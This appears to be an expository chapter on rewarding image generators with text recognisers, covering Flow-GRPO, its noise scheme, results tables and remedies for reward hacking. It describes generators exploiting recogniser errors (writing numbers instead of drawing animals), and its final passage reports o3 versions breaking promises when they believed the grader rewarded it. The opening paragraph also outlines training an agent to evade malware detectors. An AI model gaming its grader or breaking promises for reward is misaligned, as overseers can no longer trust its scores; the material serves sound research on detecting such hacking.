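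Reinforcement learning is worth using when the input can change only through a sequence of discrete edits, and the effect of each edit depends on the earlier ones or on the particular file. This is true of malware detectors, which also provide the strongest evidence that a trained agent beats random edits. The recogniser's owner should train the agent on a private copy, where queries are free and don't get flagged, and the model stays fixed until the test is over. There should also be many inputs to test, so that the agent can reuse what it learns. The owner can first try random edits with the same list of edits and the same number of queries, because a trained agent would add little if those already find most of the weaknesses.

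## Recognition systems as a source of reward

Image generators often misspell words. A generator asked for a sign that reads HELLO may draw HELO, or leave a stroke out of an L. Engineers can correct much of this by running a text recogniser on each picture and rewarding the generator when the recogniser finds the requested words. The generator is then the agent, and training uses the same score-function estimator as an attack. Unlike an attacker, the designer wants the recogniser to be right, but training also reinforces any images that earn reward because the recogniser misread them.

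### A reward for readable words

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available image generator, on 20,000 prompts that each asked for a sign with a particular text. Each picture earned:

reward = max(1 − edit distance / target length, 0)

The edit distance here is between the text the reader found and the requested text. HELLO has five characters, so a picture that reads HELO is one edit away and gets a reward of 0.8. A picture with no text is five edits away and gets 0. A picture that reads HELLO HELLO has six extra characters, which would make the reward negative, so the formula raises it to 0.

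This reward suits a policy gradient because it gives partial credit. The designers also run the reader themselves, so it stays the same during training and queries require only computing time.

### Making a deterministic generator random

The estimator needs a random policy, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 is deterministic after it draws its initial noise.

The generator belongs to a family called flow-matching models. Write x₀ for a finished picture, x₁ for pure noise and t for the noise level, which falls from 1 to 0 as the picture forms. A partly finished picture is a mixture:

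x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

A neural network predicts the velocity v = x₁ − x₀ from x_t. Subtracting v × Δ from x_t lowers the noise level by Δ, and repeating this step produces the picture. In principle, one can calculate the probability that this process produces a given picture, but *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) explains that this is much harder than for a bell-curve policy.

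Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at every step and correct for it:

x_(t−Δ) = x_t − [v + (σ²/2t)(x_t + (1 − t)v)] Δ + σ√Δ ε

Here ε is new noise drawn from a standard normal distribution and σ = a√(t/(1 − t)), where the designer chooses a. The expression x_t + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise already in the picture. Each step thus removes a little extra old noise and replaces it with new noise.

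With t = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and a = 0.7, the original step gives 0.6 parts picture and 0.4 parts noise. The random step gives the same 0.6 parts picture, with 0.351 parts old noise and 0.221 parts new noise. Because the two noises are independent, their squares add, so the total noise is √(0.351² + 0.221²) = 0.415, close to the intended 0.4. Liu and colleagues prove that the match becomes exact as the steps shrink, so the random version produces the same range of pictures as the original.

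With only ten steps the match is not exact. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, show that the excess leaves visible noise in the finished pictures that the recogniser scores. They choose the amounts of old and new noise so that the total is always right, which in the example means keeping 0.333 parts of the old noise. In their tests, text accuracy reached 0.975 with this change and 0.966 without it, and training was faster.

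Each random step is now a draw from a bell curve whose centre depends on the network, so the derivative of its log-probability is easy to compute. Training repeats this cycle:

1. The generator draws 24 pictures for the same prompt, using ten random steps for each.
2. The text reader reads every picture, and the formula turns each reading into a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. The result is the picture's advantage.
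4. It makes the random steps behind pictures with a positive advantage more likely, and those behind pictures with a negative advantage less likely.

If four pictures earn rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. This method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses the group average as the baseline, so it needs no critic. Researchers first developed it for language models. As with the malware edits, all the steps in an episode share one reward.

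With the noise level a set to 0.1, the generator explored too little and learned slowly. A value of 0.7 worked well, and much larger values ruined the pictures so badly that every reward was zero. Using ten steps instead of the usual 40 made training more than four times as fast. After training, the designers turn the randomness off and use all 40 steps.

### Gains in text accuracy

Text accuracy on 1,000 new prompts rose from 59% to 92%. These figures are average rewards, not the share of signs that were perfect. On a 25-character sign, a score of 92% means two wrong characters.

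The same formula served as both reward and test, so any text reader mistakes that raised the reward could also have raised the test score. A later experiment with a different recogniser suggests that most of the gain is real. In *TextPecker*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator with an ordinary text reader, then scored it with their own recogniser. On a harder set of prompts, its match with the requested text rose from 0.265 to 0.462.

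*Flow-Map GRPO* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) extended the method to generators that need only a few large steps. Simply adding noise to the output of a large step does not work. In a test on photographs, doing so raised a standard measure of the gap between generated and real pictures from 25.4 to 70.1, while the corrected method lowered it to 16.7. One version of the correction predicts the finished picture, then mixes in fresh noise up to the level the next step requires.

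The table shows their results for two generators, MeanFlow and sCM, with five steps per picture. Aesthetic, DeQA and ImageReward score picture quality automatically, and higher scores are better. PickScore is a model that predicts which pictures people prefer.

| Generator and reward | Text accuracy | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow, original | 0.349 | 5.54 | 4.17 | 0.39 |
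| MeanFlow, text reward | 0.850 | 5.51 | 4.14 | 0.54 |
| MeanFlow, text and PickScore | 0.772 | 5.93 | 4.19 | 1.04 |
| sCM, original | 0.490 | 5.47 | 3.75 | 0.58 |
| sCM, text reward | 0.886 | 5.40 | 3.78 | 0.35 |
| sCM, text and PickScore | 0.857 | 5.95 | 4.33 | 0.97 |

The text reward greatly raised accuracy on both generators, but it slightly lowered the aesthetic score on both and DeQA on MeanFlow, and sharply lowered ImageReward on sCM. A reward for arranging objects correctly hurt MeanFlow more, lowering its DeQA score from 4.17 to 3.21. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

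### How training finds the recogniser's errors

Suppose a picture shows HELLO with one L so badly formed that it is no longer a letter. Four of the five characters are right, so the picture should receive a reward of 0.8. Text recognition systems often return HELLO anyway, giving the picture a reward of 1.0, because their developers train them to recover the intended word from damaged or partly hidden text.

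Suppose that half of the 24 pictures in a group have this flaw and the rest are perfect. With an accurate reader, the perfect pictures get an advantage of 1 and the flawed ones −1, so training favours whole letters. With the forgiving reader, every picture gets a reward of 1.0, so every advantage is 0 and training does not push the generator to repair the letter.

To measure how often recognisers miss broken characters in generated pictures, Zhu and colleagues asked several recognisers to report them. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missed faults and false reports. On English text, three specialist recognisers scored 0, which is unsurprising because they were not built to report broken letters. Two general models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.17 and 0.11. Recognisers also tend to skip text that is too blurred to read, so a smudged extra word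 may not lower the generator's reward.

Training can also make such errors more frequent. A picture's reward is its true accuracy plus the reader's error, and the algorithm favours pictures with a high sum. Suppose accuracy and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.05. On average, error then accounts for 0.05²/(0.2² + 0.05²), or 6%, of a picture's lead over the group average. Once most pictures are nearly right and the standard deviation of accuracy falls to 0.05, error accounts for half. The pressure to exploit the reader's errors therefore grows as less accuracy is left to gain. Random errors average out, but an error that the generator can reproduce raises the reward every time.

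In an early example, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a vision-language model, LLaVA, to judge whether generated pictures showed the requested number of animals. The generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA rewarded the writing, and security researchers call exploiting this weakness a typographic attack.

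Training can also fail when the recognition system makes no errors. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Flow-GRPO was trained on text without a safeguard, the lettering took up more and more of the picture until the rest of the scene almost disappeared. The recognition system read the words correctly, but the reward did not include anything else in the prompt. A similar method, DanceGRPO, produced horizontal and vertical stripes. Training on PickScore led to distorted bodies and nearly identical faces.

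### Reward hacking and adversarial examples

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The turtle picture is a clear case. The broken L is less clear, because the generator may have drawn broken letters before training and only failed to improve. It is reward hacking if training makes broken letters more common because the reader accepts them.

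An attacker who wanted LLaVA to miscount turtles could use the same generator, algorithm and reward, and get the same picture. The attacker would call the result an adversarial example, while the designer, who did not intend the miscount, would call it reward hacking.

In practice, an attacker usually starts from one photograph and has to stay within a perturbation budget, whereas a generator can draw anything. The attacker gains only from the recogniser's errors, while the generator also earns reward for drawing the right thing, so it tends to exploit errors where that is easier. A hack that the generator learns also persists in its weights and can affect every later picture. Designers may overlook it because their measurements record it as a success.

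Reinforcement learning may not be the method most prone to reward hacking. When a recogniser is differentiable, designers can train a generator directly on its gradient. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) cite a hypothesis that this exploits the recogniser more readily than reinforcement learning does. The hypothesis would fit the advantage white-box attacks have over black-box ones.

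### Keeping the generator close to the original

The most common remedy is a KL penalty, which discourages the generator being trained from moving away from the original. At each step, the algorithm subtracts from the objective an amount proportional to the squared distance between the centres of the two generators' bell curves. The penalty works somewhat like a perturbation budget, but it limits changes to the generator instead of changes to one picture.

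Liu and colleagues compared text training with and without the penalty:

| Measure | Original | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Aesthetic | 5.39 | 5.32 | 5.13 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 4.06 | 3.66 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.44 | 21.79 |

The penalty lowered text accuracy by one point and prevented almost all of the loss in quality. Its main drawback is longer training. Hacking still occurred on some prompts. Wang and Yu left the penalty out of most runs to save time, but put it back for the task of arranging objects because performance suffered badly without it.

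The penalty discourages all changes, including better spelling, so the designer has to find a weight that allows the useful ones. It also doesn't correct faults the original generator already had, such as broken letters.

Wang and colleagues instead limit the size of each update. GRPO already caps how much one update can raise or lower the probability of a sampled step, but they found that in image generators the cap never applied to increases, so pictures that scored well by luck could change the generator too much. They rescaled the probabilities so that the cap worked in both directions. After the same number of training steps, text accuracy was 0.93, compared with 0.94 without the change, while the average score from three other judges was 99% of the original generator's, compared with 88%. People who compared 100 pairs of pictures also preferred the new method's picture quality. On the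 object task, however, the judges' average fell to 89% of the original generator's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot eliminate hacking that comes from the recogniser's own faults.

### Using several recognisers

A picture that fools one recogniser may not fool another, so designers often add several rewards together. Hong and colleagues trained a small generator using rewards from a model of human preferences, from an object detector, and from both. The preference model alone led to garish colours, and the detector alone led to simple scenes with little variety. Training with both gave steadier results, but the pictures still had duplicated limbs and merged bodies.

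They traced this to a weakness the recognisers share. They collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that had a structural fault, such as a distorted object, and one that did not, and checked which picture each recogniser scored higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The preference model was right 53% of the time and the detector 58%, with most of the detector's failures coming from giving both pictures the same score. The best of the eight existing recognisers reached 68%. Combining recognisers helps little against a fault that none of them can detect.

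When *Flow-Map GRPO* added PickScore to the text reward, all the quality measures in the table ended above the original generator's. Text accuracy was lower than with the text reward alone, by 8 percentage points for MeanFlow and 3 for sCM. The quality gains may look larger than they are, because PickScore and some of the judges are designed to predict the same human preferences. Each additional recogniser also takes computing time to score every picture, and the designer has to choose its weight.

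### Checking with a held-out judge

A held-out judge is a recogniser used only to monitor the results, not to supply reward. It cannot prevent hacking, but designers can use it to decide when to stop training. When text training is run with and without the penalty, the version without it scores better on text accuracy but produces worse pictures, as the other measures show.

Held-out judges can also miss serious problems. When Wang and colleagues trained a generator on PickScore, the average score from the three held-out judges rose to 1.16 times its original value, even though the generated faces had become nearly identical. Each judge scores one picture at a time, so it cannot detect a lack of variety across pictures.

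The results from Hong and colleagues also weaken the evidence for the KL penalty. Of the judges that *Flow-GRPO* relied on, Aesthetic scored the undistorted picture higher in only 42% of pairs, and DeQA in only 51%. Steady scores from these two are therefore weak evidence that a generator has not started to distort bodies and objects. ImageReward, at 68%, is somewhat more informative.

Human raters are a better check but cost more, so studies use them on small samples. A held-out judge becomes less independent with use. If designers train 50 versions of a generator and keep the one the judge scores highest, they are also selecting for that judge's errors.

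### Building a better recogniser

The most direct remedy is to correct the recogniser's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues trained a text recogniser to put a marker in place of each broken character. Their reward is the average of two scores, one for matching the requested words and one for well-formed characters. The second score starts at 1 and falls by five times the share of broken characters, with a minimum of 0. For HELLO with one broken letter, the scores are 0.8 and 0, so the reward is 0.4 instead of 1.0.

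They tested each part of this design on Flux.1-dev, another image generator:

| Reward | Well-formed characters | Match with requested text |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 67.2% | 0.336 |
| Ordinary reader, edit distance | 97.6% | 0.602 |
| Ordinary reader, word matching | 97.6% | 0.644 |
| New reader, word matching | 98.4% | 0.702 |
| New reader, word matching, score for well-formed characters | 98.8% | 0.719 |

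Reward from the ordinary reader had already removed most of the broken characters, even though that reader can report almost none of them. This is probably because it misreads badly broken letters, which lowers the reward, and reads only the mildly broken ones correctly. The full design halved the share that remained, from 2.4% to 1.2%. About a third of the gain in matching the requested text came from comparing word by word, which does not need a new reader.

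The new reader also scored the results in this table, so its mistakes could have inflated them. Tests with ordinary readers give some independent support for the gain in readable text. When the new reward replaced the ordinary one, Flux.1-dev's text score rose from 0.754 to 0.845 and from 0.736 to 0.811 on two English benchmarks, and did not change on a third. These tests cannot confirm that there are fewer broken letters, because ordinary readers count broken letters as correct.

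Most of the work is in building the reader, which took 1.4 million labelled examples, about half of them annotated by people. Using it added only about 2% to training time, from 5.40 to 5.52 hours per 100 steps. It handles only English and Chinese, and it is less reliable on highly decorative lettering, where a deliberate flourish can look like a fault. Rewarding only the text still made the pictures less attractive, so Zhu and colleagues added two rewards for appearance in a later experiment.

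A recogniser made with little data can also help. Hong and colleagues used about 200 pictures to refine the instructions for an existing vision-language model, which then preferred the sound picture to the flawed one in 80% of their pairs. Its mistakes in the other 20% still leave a generator plenty of errors to exploit. Adding this model to the preference model and detector raised a realism score from 0.48 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.60 to 0.52.

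*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds separate rewards against hacks that the developers have already seen. Some of its reward models encouraged unrequested, garbled text, which a check can catch from the picture alone. To catch gradual changes in the generator's output, it compares each picture with one that the original generator draws from the same prompt. Such checks can work well, but they can only be written after someone notices the hack.

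### What this means for learned graders

The same problem applies when developers use learned graders to train and assess language models. A grader may be accurate on ordinary answers but much less accurate on answers from a model trained to maximise its score. A high score from the grader that supplied the reward is therefore weak evidence that the model has improved as intended. Developers need to retest the grader on the trained model's answers, with people or a substantially different grader checking a sample.

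An image generator can exploit a text reader without representing it, but a language model may also act on what it believes about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training and gave them false beliefs about what their grader rewarded. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%.
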